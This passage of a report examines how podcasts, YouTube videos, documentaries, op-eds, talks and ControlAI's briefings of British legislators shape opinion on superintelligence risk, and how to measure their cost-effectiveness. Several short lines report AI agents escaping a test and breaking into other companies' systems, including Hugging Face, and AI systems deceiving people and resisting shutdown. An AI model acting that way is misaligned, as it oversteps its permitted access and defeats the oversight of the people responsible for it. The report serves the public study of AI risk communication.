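This reversal is the study's main strength, because if fights simply attracted or created conservatives, the effect would go in the same direction every time. Talk radio is harder to study because Rush Limbaugh, its leading conservative voice for three decades, never changed sides. Conservatives chose to listen to him, so it is hard to tell how much he led his listeners and how much he reflected their views. They also tuned in for politics, so even clear proof that he influenced them would be weak evidence about hosts whose audiences come for something else.

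### Testing the assumptions

Several checks support the result. Young men's voting in host counties was not already shifting before the events. Events held after an election were not correlated with its result, as they would be if the UFC were choosing places where young men were changing anyway. NASCAR races and boxing matches had no comparable effect. UFC events also did not affect elections held in the same years without Sanders or Trump as a candidate. The effects shrank with distance from the venue.

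Some of the 2024 effect may come from the UFC rather than Rogan, because Trump often attends UFC events and is popular with its fans. Ash and colleagues reply that Trump's ties to the UFC can't explain the shift towards Democrats in the Sanders years. That's true, but those ties could still have mattered in 2024, so the 2.5 points may combine Rogan's influence with Trump's own.

The timing is also awkward, because Rogan formally endorsed Trump on the eve of the November 2024 election, months after the primaries. The study counts an episode as an "endorsement" when a language model finds more favourable than critical segments about a candidate. Over the whole period, only 0.36% of segments praised Trump and 1.70% criticised him. On 50 segments that the researchers labelled by hand for political slant, the model matched their labels 52% of the time, though random errors of this kind should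 blur a trend rather than create one.

The records show which party's primary someone voted in, but not whom they voted for. Trump faced no serious Republican rival in 2020, and Joe Biden faced no serious Democratic one in 2024. If Rogan only made young men more interested in politics, more of them might have voted in whichever primary was still competitive, which was the Democratic one in 2020 and the Republican one in 2024. The podcast would still have affected their behaviour, but by mobilising them rather than persuading them. Both parties had competitive primaries in 2016, so data from that year could help distinguish mobilisation from persuasion, but the published estimate combines 2016 with 2020.

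The biggest puzzle is why the estimated effect is so large. If an extra half a percentage point of young men listened each day for 150 days, that comes to less than one extra day of Rogan per young man. If each new listener tuned in one day in five, about 2.4% of young men would have become listeners. Even if all of them had then switched to the Republican primary, the change would have been slightly smaller than the estimate. Luth's records may miss a lot of listening on other devices, and listeners may have passed on what they heard to friends, as the two-step flow would predict. Young men who vote in primaries may also listen more than those who don't. But the true effect could easily be smaller than the estimate. Luth's data also begin after Rogan changed sides, so for the Sanders years, Google searches are the only evidence that events raised interest in Rogan.

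The study gives good evidence that exposure to Rogan affected which primary some young men voted in, but its estimate of how many is much less reliable.

### Podcasts and the gap between young men and women

Many commentators credited podcasts with winning young men for Trump in 2024. *Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (2026) examined this claim with two sets of survey data and the content of 36,659 podcast episodes from that year. It describes "gendered media spaces", in which men and women choose entertainment that suits their tastes and so hear different political messages without looking for them. For example, a man who picks a podcast because it covers fighting also hears its politics.

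Podcasts may have contributed to the widening gap between young men and women, but they appear to account for only a small part of it. The analysis is correlational, so even that part may reflect differences in who listens to podcasts rather than an effect of listening.

This is consistent with the Rogan study. A podcast can affect the people it reaches and still explain little of a national trend, because most young men hear only a little of it. The voter records in Ash and colleagues also point to other causes. Among primary voters aged 19 to 23, the gap between men and women began to widen in 2018, when Rogan still leaned towards Sanders. By the study's estimates, exposure to him should have narrowed the gap in 2020. Similar gaps have opened in many other countries, where an American podcast is unlikely to be the main reason.

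The idea of gendered media spaces may be more useful to communicators than the argument about Trump. A warning about superintelligence on Rogan's podcast and similar shows will reach a mostly male audience and may reach very few young women, even though more women than men think AI is moving too fast.

### How effects build up and fade

Repeated exposure may keep moving people's views, or it may only replace what has worn off and hold their views in place. The creator experiment fits the second pattern slightly better. Followers of political creators knew more about the news than the control group in both surveys, but their lead fell from 19 points to 14. The difference in policy views between followers of progressive creators and the placebo group disappeared between October and January, even though the quizzes continued until late December.

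Most of the gap closed because the placebo group moved back from the right after the election. Simple forgetting doesn't explain the disappearance, since people were still watching. The effect on a combined measure of policy views, donations, party preferences and votes, which was not planned in advance, held steady or grew slightly. By January, viewers of both kinds of progressive creator were about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of the control group on this measure.

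Chmel and colleagues also found that people kept watching the creators after the payments ended. This may be the biggest difference between creators and the messages in survey experiments. A person who reads an argument about AI in a questionnaire will probably never see it again, but a new follower of a creator may hear related remarks for years without further effort by the campaign.

In the Rogan study, exposure faded faster than the effect on voting. The rise in Google searches lasted about three months, and the increase in listening was largest in the first 150 days. The effect on voting appeared in elections up to two years after an event, then became small and unclear. Some young men may have kept listening or formed a political habit that no longer depended on Rogan. Neither study shows how long one episode's effect would last if the listener never heard the subject again.

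### What would differ for superintelligence

The creator experiment and the Rogan study both took place in a country where most people had already taken a political side. Many listeners have no settled party line on superintelligence, which could make them easier to persuade because they have no position to defend. In the experiments with personal scenarios described earlier, people who knew little about a subject tended to change their views more. Chmel and colleagues also found signs of larger effects on people who did not already share progressive views.

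Views that form easily can also change back easily. A podcast host who interviews a different expert each week may present superintelligence as a threat to humanity in one episode and as a fantasy in the next. Lex Fridman's listeners, for example, have heard both Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Even if each episode changed listeners' views, the average effect of such a series could be close to zero, as it was for Rogan across all elections. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, readers' estimates of the risk fell when counterarguments accompanied the arguments.

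The host's own opinion may therefore matter more than any guest's. Listeners have a relationship with the host, whom they hear every week, while a visiting AI researcher talks for a few hours and leaves. A host who became worried about AI and kept mentioning it between conversations about sport would come much closer to meeting the theory's conditions. By the same reasoning, a host who jokes about "doomers" every week could undo the effect of a good interview.

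The creator experiment suggests a way to do this. The Better Internet Initiative supplied facts and checked the videos, but let creators choose their subjects and speak in their own voice. An organisation could do the same with creators who make videos about parenting, science or work, most of whose followers would never seek out a programme about AI risk. It would have to ensure that the creators clearly disclosed that they were being paid. Critics already accuse the AI safety movement of running coordinated campaigns, and a secret network of paid creators would prove them right and damage the trust that makes creators persuasive.

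Short videos are probably better suited to reporting events than to making long arguments. A creator can explain in a minute that an AI system escaped a test and broke into another company's computers. It takes longer to explain why training might give a system the wrong goal and why people might then be unable to correct it, so podcasts should have an advantage there. But nobody has tested whether listeners can restate that argument after a long episode. Followers in the creator experiment learned a good deal about political news, but much of it was simple facts, such as which state Tim Walz governed.

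The parties have not settled their positions on superintelligence, but that may change. Trump has called the danger a hoax, Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and some Republicans already see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Once listeners know their party's position, many will hear an episode about superintelligence as ordinary politics and may resist it as they would a campaign advert. If hosts have an unusual opportunity to shape opinion on the subject, it is probably greatest before then.

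## The reach, cost and content of podcasts, films and books on superintelligence

In 2025 and 2026, a forecast, a book, several YouTube videos and a documentary brought the warning about superintelligence to people who don't read research papers. The makers of the videos know almost to the minute how long people watched, and some have published their cost per hour of viewing. They know much less about what viewers understood, and hardly anything about what viewers did next.

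### A forecast, a video and a book

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast written as a story. In it, AI companies automate their own research, and superintelligence follows within months. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a few people keep control of the AI.

Many people know the forecast only from retellings. The best-documented one is a video by AI in Context, a YouTube channel that 80,000 Hours started in 2025. 80,000 Hours is a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. The presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor, and the video looks more like a film than a lecture. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million, and people had watched it for 1.4 million hours, or about ten minutes per view. The channel's next video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", drew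 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours of watch time.

The team thinks the story kept people watching. But critics complained that the video barely covered how much the forecast depends on its authors' guesses, and one objected that it contained no argument. Viewers of a story like this can remember exactly what happens and still not know why training might give an AI system the wrong goal.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the argument at length. It came out in September 2025 and sold well enough to reach the *New York Times* bestseller list, but sales don't measure how many buyers finished it. If reading a book takes about 1,000 minutes, the 1.4 million hours that people spent on the *AI 2027* video equal about 84,000 complete readings.

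### Specialist and general interviews

Dwarkesh Patel's podcast consists of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers. Two people who helped write the forecast *AI 2027* presented it there. Patel's listeners include billionaires and talented students, and advertisers pay a lot to reach them. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) compares YouTube channels that warn about AI but leaves his out. Chen wanted to include it because of who listens, but Abramovitch thought too few of the episodes were about AI safety.

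Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* talks to a general audience about politics and ideas. In October 2026 he interviewed David Robinson, who had just resigned as OpenAI's head of safety transparency. *Ex-AI Employee David Robinson Says They Built 'Alien Mind'* (Leeman, 2026) reports that Klein asked whether AI was software or an alien mind, and Robinson chose the alien mind. He explained that developers grow such a system rather than engineer it, and that nobody knows why the main stage of training works. This is close to the argument about training and goals, in words a newcomer can follow. Robinson also said he thought humanity would survive, but the headline left that out, so people who read nothing else got a more frightening message than Klein's listeners did.

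### "The AI Doc"

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows its co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, as he asks experts what sort of world his child will live in. WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026) reports that the filmmakers interviewed more than 40 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their first 80 or so emails to people in the industry got six replies. The filmmakers present predictions of mass unemployment and war alongside promises of medical breakthroughs, without choosing between them.

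The documentary *The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It took $646,020 in its first weekend, 61% less in its second, and $1,271,825 over its two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At about $12 a ticket, that total is roughly 106,000 people. The film began streaming on Peacock in May and on Netflix on 15 September, according to Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026).

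The table compares the cinema audience with the audiences of three online works. One is *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 2024 short film about television writers who have to make a superintelligent AI their villain.

| Work | Audience | Total viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context's video on *AI 2027* | 8.9 million views | 84 million minutes |
| AI in Context's video on Grok | 2.7 million views | 25 million minutes |
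| *The AI Doc*, US cinemas only | about 106,000 tickets (estimate) | 11 million minutes, if everyone stayed to the end |
| *Writing Doom* | 507,000 views | 4.6 million minutes (estimate) |

People spent nearly eight times as long in total watching a free video about a forecast as they spent watching a film by Oscar winners in cinemas. The film's release on Netflix may have reversed that. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose founders appear in the film, writes in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people can now see it. That figure includes everyone with access to the film, so it doesn't show how many people have watched it.

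### What a minute of attention costs

Abramovitch and Chen wanted donors to be able to compare such projects in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar:

(views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message) ÷ cost

YouTube supplies the views and lengths. Where creators didn't share their own data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched a third of each video. Cost includes unpaid work at its market rate, minus any advertising income. The other three factors are judgements:

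- Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world and usually between 1 and 10 for a channel's viewers. For an audience consisting only of the US president, Abramovitch suggests it might be a billion.
- Fidelity measures how important the message is and how well it gets across. The standard is an average minute by Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about a decade. If you would swap ten minutes of some other video for one of his, its fidelity is 0.1.
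- Alignment runs from 1, for the message you most want people to hear, to −1 for its exact opposite.

The 27-minute film *Writing Doom* has 507,000 views. At an average of one third watched per view, that comes to 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interview clips about AI on TikTok, thinks the film's director, Suzy Shepherd, spent less than $20,000, not counting her own time. The film also won a $20,000 prize. If the prize is used as an estimate of the full cost, the film got 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. If the true cost was $40,000, it got 114.

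Abramovitch estimates that good AI safety channels get 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. By comparison, he calculates that paying people the average world wage to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting an existing video on YouTube about 8. Channels that earn money from their videos did best, as did well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes, while long podcasts and very short clips did worse. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had the most views on the list but ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness because it had spent $4.4 million.

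### How far the weights decide the ranking

Abramovitch and Chen invited readers to enter their own weights, and the choice greatly affects the results. Trazzi gave his TikTok clips ten times the weight that Abramovitch had given them. The table applies several of these weights to *Writing Doom*, with its views and cost unchanged.

| Weights borrowed from | Audience × fidelity × alignment | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
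|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch on Robert Miles | 12 | 2,738 |
| Abramovitch on the podcast Cognitive Revolution | 2.4 | 548 |
| Trazzi on his own TikTok clips | 1.0 | 228 |
| Abramovitch on Trazzi's TikTok clips | 0.1 | 23 |

The same film could be the most cost-effective option available or barely better than paying strangers to watch it. No plausible error in the view count would make that much difference.

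The data weren't solid either. Trazzi commented under the published ranking that Abramovitch had underestimated his TikTok viewing time about tenfold, and had counted $24,000 of work as his cost when his grant had so far covered $8,000. With Trazzi's figures, his result rose from 18 minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch insisted on counting unpaid work, because leaving it out would let creators improve their score by not paying themselves. Trazzi then accepted a cost of $26,000 and arrived at 160 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting. His own weights put him among the good channels, but Abramovitch's reduce his result to 16.

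Miles had a similar complaint. In the comments on the forum version of the study, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, he calculated that it had underrated him by a factor of 12 to 15 because it overstated his funding and ignored his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel. Chen replied that the cost figure was meant to include Miles's unpaid time. Chen also said he was more confident about the order of the channels than about the absolute numbers. Corrections this large make rankings of neighbouring channels worthless, though a hundredfold gap probably reflects a real difference.

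The audience weight is also a problem for anyone who wants to reach outside audiences. Abramovitch rated Miles's viewers so highly partly because he had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and all of them named Miles. He had met nearly all of these people at two social venues for the San Francisco AI crowd, and he admits that this biased the answers. He also says he cares most about viewers who might go into technical AI safety work. That aim makes sense for recruiting, but someone who wants to reach nurses, pastors or retired judges should use very different weights, and would get a different ranking.

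### Watching, learning and acting

Even a perfect count of minutes would measure only exposure. One commenter, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube was built for advertisers, who need people to see an advert but don't care whether they learn from it. Abramovitch agrees that the real aim is to get people to think, change careers, protest and write to politicians, but he defends minutes as an imperfect stand-in for engagement.

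Another critic, Michael Dickens, doubts that the hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first by a wide margin. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had acted because of a one-minute video. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, supported Abramovitch by pointing out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than of a long video, which suggests that short clips have little influence on what people buy.

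Abramovitch's own preferences don't quite fit his measure, though. When asked to choose between 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction and 4 million watching for an hour, he leaned towards the introduction, without being sure. The hour scores higher on his formula, with 240 million minutes against 200 million. He was confident in preferring the hour only if 5 or 6 million people watched it. So he too seems to think later minutes are worth somewhat less, and the disagreement is about how much less.

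A more direct approach is to count what viewers do. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) describes a video by the small channel Siliconversations that was devoted entirely to urging people to email their political representatives with a tool from ControlAI. It led to over 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had about 18 times as many views but, as far as Trazzi could learn from the people involved, led to far fewer emails. A ranking by viewer-minutes would place the Rational Animations video well above the other.

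The comparison is informative because both videos promoted the same tool, but it covers only two videos, and the small channel's followers may have been keener to begin with. Counting emails also favours quick actions over slow ones, as Trazzi recognises. Someone may change career years after the first video, and by then nobody can say which video deserves the credit. Trazzi wants to add factors for originality and for how neglected a type of video is, but these would be two more judgements in a formula that already depends too much on judgement.

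Surveys are a third way to measure the effect on audiences. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that places articles about AI risk in newspapers, asks people about AI before and after they read or watch something. Its founder reports that on average 22% come to see AI as an existential risk and still do when asked again later. Multiplying that percentage by estimated readership gives 1.8 million people. The total is less reliable than the percentage because the founder admits that the readership estimates may be too high.

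### Whether the audience is new

Reach also matters little if most of a video's viewers already agree with it. Viewers of AI safety channels tend to subscribe to several of them, so five videos with a million views each may have far fewer than five million viewers in total. Trazzi, for example, got to know *AI 2027* through Patel's interview, the original text, a video by Spartz and then the AI in Context video. A funder adding up those audiences would count him four times, though he says each source helped him understand the forecast better.

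Abramovitch doesn't regard repeat viewing as waste. He thinks people often need one to three years of contact with such ideas before they change career, so the videos may affect repeat viewers most. This argument works for recruitment but is weaker when the aim is to widen public support, because showing the same fan a tenth video adds little. Some creators also buy views through advertising. Abramovitch is content to count these views because the cost includes the advertising, but people who didn't choose a video probably watch it less attentively.

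AI in Context has some evidence that it reached new viewers. 80,000 Hours advertised the *AI 2027* video to the 500,000 people on its mailing list, so some of the early viewers already followed the organization. The share of people who clicked on the video rose as YouTube recommended it to others. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, endorsed the Grok video. His endorsement had no visible effect on views, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

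The *AI 2027* video cost about $160,000, including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. The Grok video cost about 40 cents per hour. The channel's team estimates that an hour of viewing is worth between one three-hundredth and a third of an hour of reading on the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are more likely to be people the organisation would otherwise have missed, but they are less likely to belong to its intended audience, and watching takes less effort than reading. On these estimates, the *AI 2027* video cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of each hour of reading.

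The team considers even $33 cheap compared with the organisation's other programmes. That makes the spending a reasonable bet for 80,000 Hours, but a hundredfold range in cost means the team doesn't really know what it got for its money. It acknowledges that it has little data on who watches or whether their behaviour changes.

### What Joe Rogan's listeners heard

Fidelity is the hardest factor to judge, especially when a host with no technical background passes on the warning in his own words. Joe Rogan, who talked about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, told the physicist Carlo Rovelli in mid-September of his "crazy hope" that people would one day hand government work to AI, possibly including decisions about war. Scribner (2026), in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, notes that in the same conversation Rogan called the thought of AI taking over the world horrifying.

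By 29 September Rogan sounded more alarmed. indy100's *Joe Rogan shares his fears over the future of AI* quotes him saying "I think we're in trouble". He said AI systems were only breaking into websites so far but might take over the power grid next. By November he had calmed down. He described AI as a digital life form about to hatch and said he was nervous but not scared, according to the celebrity news site RadarOnline's *Joe Rogan Sounds Alarm Over Major 'Worldwide' Tech Outages* (2026). He also wondered whether AI had caused a run of computer failures, which Microsoft and the US transportation secretary attributed to a software bug and a badly installed router.

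Parts of this match what researchers say. Rogan moved from a real incident to a larger danger of the same kind, and he understood that developers are not fully in control. A person can fear that AI will seize power and still want to give it some, so his hope about government doesn't simply contradict his fear. But giving AI power is safe only if it has the right goals and people can take the power back, and researchers say nobody can yet guarantee either. A listener could come away from the episode wanting AI to have power, which is the outcome the warning is about.

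Abramovitch and Chen's formula works badly for such an episode. Someone who wants humans to stay in control would score Rogan's alarm as positive and his hope as negative, and the two might cancel out, leaving a score of zero for millions of hours of listening. But listeners wouldn't average the two, because some would remember the part about the power grid and others the part about the end of war.

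Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, answered Rogan by calling AI a tool without a soul or conscience, unfit to make decisions about war. AI safety researchers share her conclusion, but a tool is nearly the opposite of the alien mind Robinson describes. Someone who listened to Rogan, Klein and Kremer that autumn would have heard three different accounts of what AI is, all from people worried about it.

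### Hopes for a decisive film

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, hopes *The AI Doc* will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. His organisation asked supporters to help create a moment that would permanently change the course of AI. An earlier television film, *The Day After*, raised similar hopes. It showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath, and about 100 million Americans watched when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Peace groups hoped it would turn the public against the arms race, and supporters of President Reagan's policies feared it would.

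Surveys before and after the broadcast found a much smaller effect than either side expected. The film made people think more about nuclear war but hardly changed their views on arms policy. Trippenbach and colleagues are right that it affected the public, as long as the effect means attention and worry rather than new opinions on policy.

One likely reason is that most Americans already feared nuclear war and supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, so the film contained little that they didn't believe. ABC also followed it with an interview in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the government's policy, and then a panel debate. Viewers heard the counterarguments within minutes, and in the AI Impacts survey, counterarguments reversed the effect of a warning.

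*The AI Doc* faces both obstacles. Most Americans polled in September 2026 already said that AI might threaten humanity, and the film itself includes counterarguments, giving optimists equal room. It also reached Netflix a week after Jacob Coxon resigned, so any effect of the film will be very hard to separate from the effect of that news. Its producer Diane Becker said it was out of date from the minute they started, and it took almost three years to make.

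Netflix has since produced a film more quickly. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) describes *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute film about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The film came out on 12 October, within three months of the attack. A short film about one real event has a more modest aim than changing the course of history, but it resembles the message that seemed to work in the Engagious focus groups, and it tells viewers something they probably didn't know.

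Reagan may have been the most important viewer of *The Day After*. He saw it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of nuclear missiles, but he already disliked nuclear weapons before he saw the film, and nobody can show that it changed his policy. If a president gets a weight of a billion, as Abramovitch suggests, Reagan's viewing counts for more than that of the entire television audience of 100 million Americans, even if each of them gets a weight of seven.

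## Reaching decision-makers and educated audiences through articles, talks and briefings

Advocates can approach legislators, officials and editors one at a time because there are so few of them. A large randomised experiment shows that a single newspaper article can change the opinions of people who work in politics and policy. The evidence on talks and briefings about superintelligence is weaker, because most of it comes from the people who gave them.

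### Newspaper articles

An op-ed is a newspaper article in which a writer from outside the paper's staff argues for a position. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave people one of five real op-eds or nothing, then asked everyone the same policy questions. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax for the United States.

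The researchers ran the experiment on 3,571 members of the public, whom they paid through an online marketplace for small tasks, and on 2,181 "elites". (The original text gives slightly lower numbers, which *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* corrects.) They recruited the elites by emailing 32,498 journalists, think-tank scholars, law professors, legislative staff, lobbyists and financiers, and offered no payment because many officials aren't allowed to accept gifts. About 7% took part. Others said they were too busy, and many journalists said their employers didn't allow it. The elite sample therefore consists of policy professionals who had time for an unpaid survey, and probably includes few people with much power.

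The table shows how far each op-ed moved its readers towards the writer's position straight after reading, in standard deviations.

| Subject of the op-ed | Public | Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street's benefits | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Healthcare for veterans | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Funding for Amtrak, the national railway | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Flat income tax | 0.49 | 0.10 (unclear) |
| Treatment of climate sceptics | 0.28 | not shown |

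The averages are 0.52 for the public and 0.28 for elites. Without the climate op-ed, which the elites never saw, the public's average is 0.58, about twice the elites'. Coppock and colleagues understate this gap when they call the op-eds only marginally more persuasive among the public. One likely reason for the gap is that policy professionals had already heard the case for a flat tax many times. Fewer of them will have heard a full argument about superintelligence, so an op-ed on it might persuade them more.

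Ten days later, about half the effect had gone. The researchers surveyed the public again after 30 days, and the effect had hardly shrunk further. They didn't survey the elites again after the tenth day, so the evidence for a lasting effect on elites covers only ten days. The researchers suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind, which wears off quickly, and gives readers information, which they keep.

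Participants couldn't skip the op-ed as newspaper readers can, and they saw no opposing article, so the researchers say the effects may be an upper limit. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, employed two of the three authors and paid the participants, and its scholars wrote four of the op-eds. The team did register most of its analyses in advance and had permission to publish any result.

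Coppock and colleagues also estimated the cost of changing a mind:

cost of the op-ed ÷ (number of readers × share who change their minds)

On their cautious assumptions, an op-ed costs $50,000 to place, reaches 200,000 readers and changes the minds of 10% of them, which comes to $2.50 per person persuaded. That figure uses the effect immediately after reading. If half of the effect disappears within ten days, each lasting change costs about $5, which is still cheap. But even a very successful op-ed reaches only about 0.2% of American adults, so changing a tenth of its readers' minds would shift national opinion by just 0.02 percentage points. An op-ed about superintelligence is therefore more useful for reaching the officials and editors who read the opinion page than for shifting national opinion.

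### The Harvard talk

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public lecture at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. About half of those who completed both surveys had jobs outside academia.

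For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, using the midpoint of each range. Most of them (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one afterwards and 6 a lower one. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the median of such answers can exaggerate a small shift because it normally jumps from one midpoint to the next.

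People who knew little about the subject moved most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. Two lowered it, which is too few to show that experts in general would become less worried. All the groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the newcomers' larger shift. But the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, and people whose minds had just changed might have remembered knowing less than they really had.

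These figures leave out the 91 of 180 attendees who had no matched answers. If their estimates did not change, the average rise for the whole audience was about 3 points (89 × 6.4 ÷ 180). If their estimates fell by about 6 points on average, there was no overall rise. They may have just ignored the survey, but people who disliked the talk may also have been more likely to leave early.

The study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it. Politeness might explain some of the rise, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the effect may have faded as it did for the op-eds. The people who came were also unusually worried already, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study is therefore weak evidence of how a sceptical audience would respond.

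Still, the result is mildly encouraging for speakers, because estimates rose even though Kestin raised counterarguments. In the AI Impacts survey, written counterarguments lowered them. Soares could answer each objection as it came up, which a writer can't do. A debate against a determined sceptic would be a harder test.

The event also made people more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little beforehand. This isn't obviously good, because an hour with one advocate and a friendly questioner gives people little reason to be confident about the future of humanity.

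### Ten-minute conversations

A private conversation lets the speaker listen as well as talk. Many campaigners believe that people become easier to persuade when someone listens to them without judging. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,485 Americans, who each discussed unauthorised immigration with a trained canvasser for about ten minutes by video.

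The researchers independently varied whether canvassers told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and these effects were still present five weeks later. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and consider the conversation more carefully, but it didn't make the conversation any more persuasive.

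Someone meeting a legislator therefore has reason to prepare a good example rather than rely on charm. Listening can still help, because an official who likes a visitor may agree to a second meeting or introduce them to colleagues, which the experiment didn't measure. Immigration also suits such stories because the person in the story exists and has already suffered, whereas no superintelligent AI has yet killed anyone. The nearest equivalents are real incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, and the experiences of people like Jacob Coxon.

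### ControlAI's briefings

The best-documented attempt to brief legislators about superintelligence is ControlAI's campaign in Britain. Leticia García Martínez, who runs it, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, nearly all of them to legislators in person. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the campaign started with no contacts in Parliament. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and recruitment sped up.

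At each meeting, ControlAI asks the legislator to sign a short public statement. When staff first showed it to MPs and their assistants, everyone warned them that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word and had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About half of the legislators it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards.

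A legislator could sign the statement while thinking extinction very unlikely, and without supporting a ban. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called for action on the risk of extinction, which is true whether or not they are right about the risk. It also says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

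García Martínez also describes what works in the meetings:

- Legislators were surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, no engineer programmed them to.
- One legislator interrupted to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Since then, García Martínez has mentioned practical steps earlier in the conversation.
- A legislator's party made less difference than personal background, such as knowledge of computer science or previous work on environmental problems. ControlAI gives every party the same message, since contradictory versions would destroy trust.
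- Admitting the limits of one's knowledge works better than sounding sure, because legislators constantly meet people who sound sure.
- It is worth accepting a coffee even when time is short. García Martínez once declined one to save time, and a colleague explained afterwards that visitors who rush through their talking points seem to be selling something.

This advice is sensible, and some of it fits the research, but it comes from someone who had no other approach to compare with her own. To find out whether mentioning practical steps early helps, ControlAI would have to do so in a randomly chosen half of its meetings and compare the results with those of the other half.

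### How far to trust the results

The signatures are the most reliable part of ControlAI's record, because they are public. When they passed 100, City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* named Des Browne, a former defence secretary, among the leading supporters. It is much harder to know how many signatories changed their minds because of a briefing. Legislators who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more open to the subject than those who refuse. García Martínez acknowledges that other things also helped, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

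lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and places it at or near the top for speed of recruitment, with only about three staff briefing British politicians. The assessment comes from members of a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, as they openly declare. Their comparison also depends on who counts as a parliamentarian. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and the rest are split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. It had a sympathetic press and a popular cause, so ControlAI's result is still impressive, but it isn't clearly the fastest.

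Signatures also don't easily lead to laws. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 8 September the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. It had no government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law. By October, however, more than 70 MPs and peers were urging Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban (The Jakarta Post, *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*, 2026), a stronger demand than the one in the original statement.

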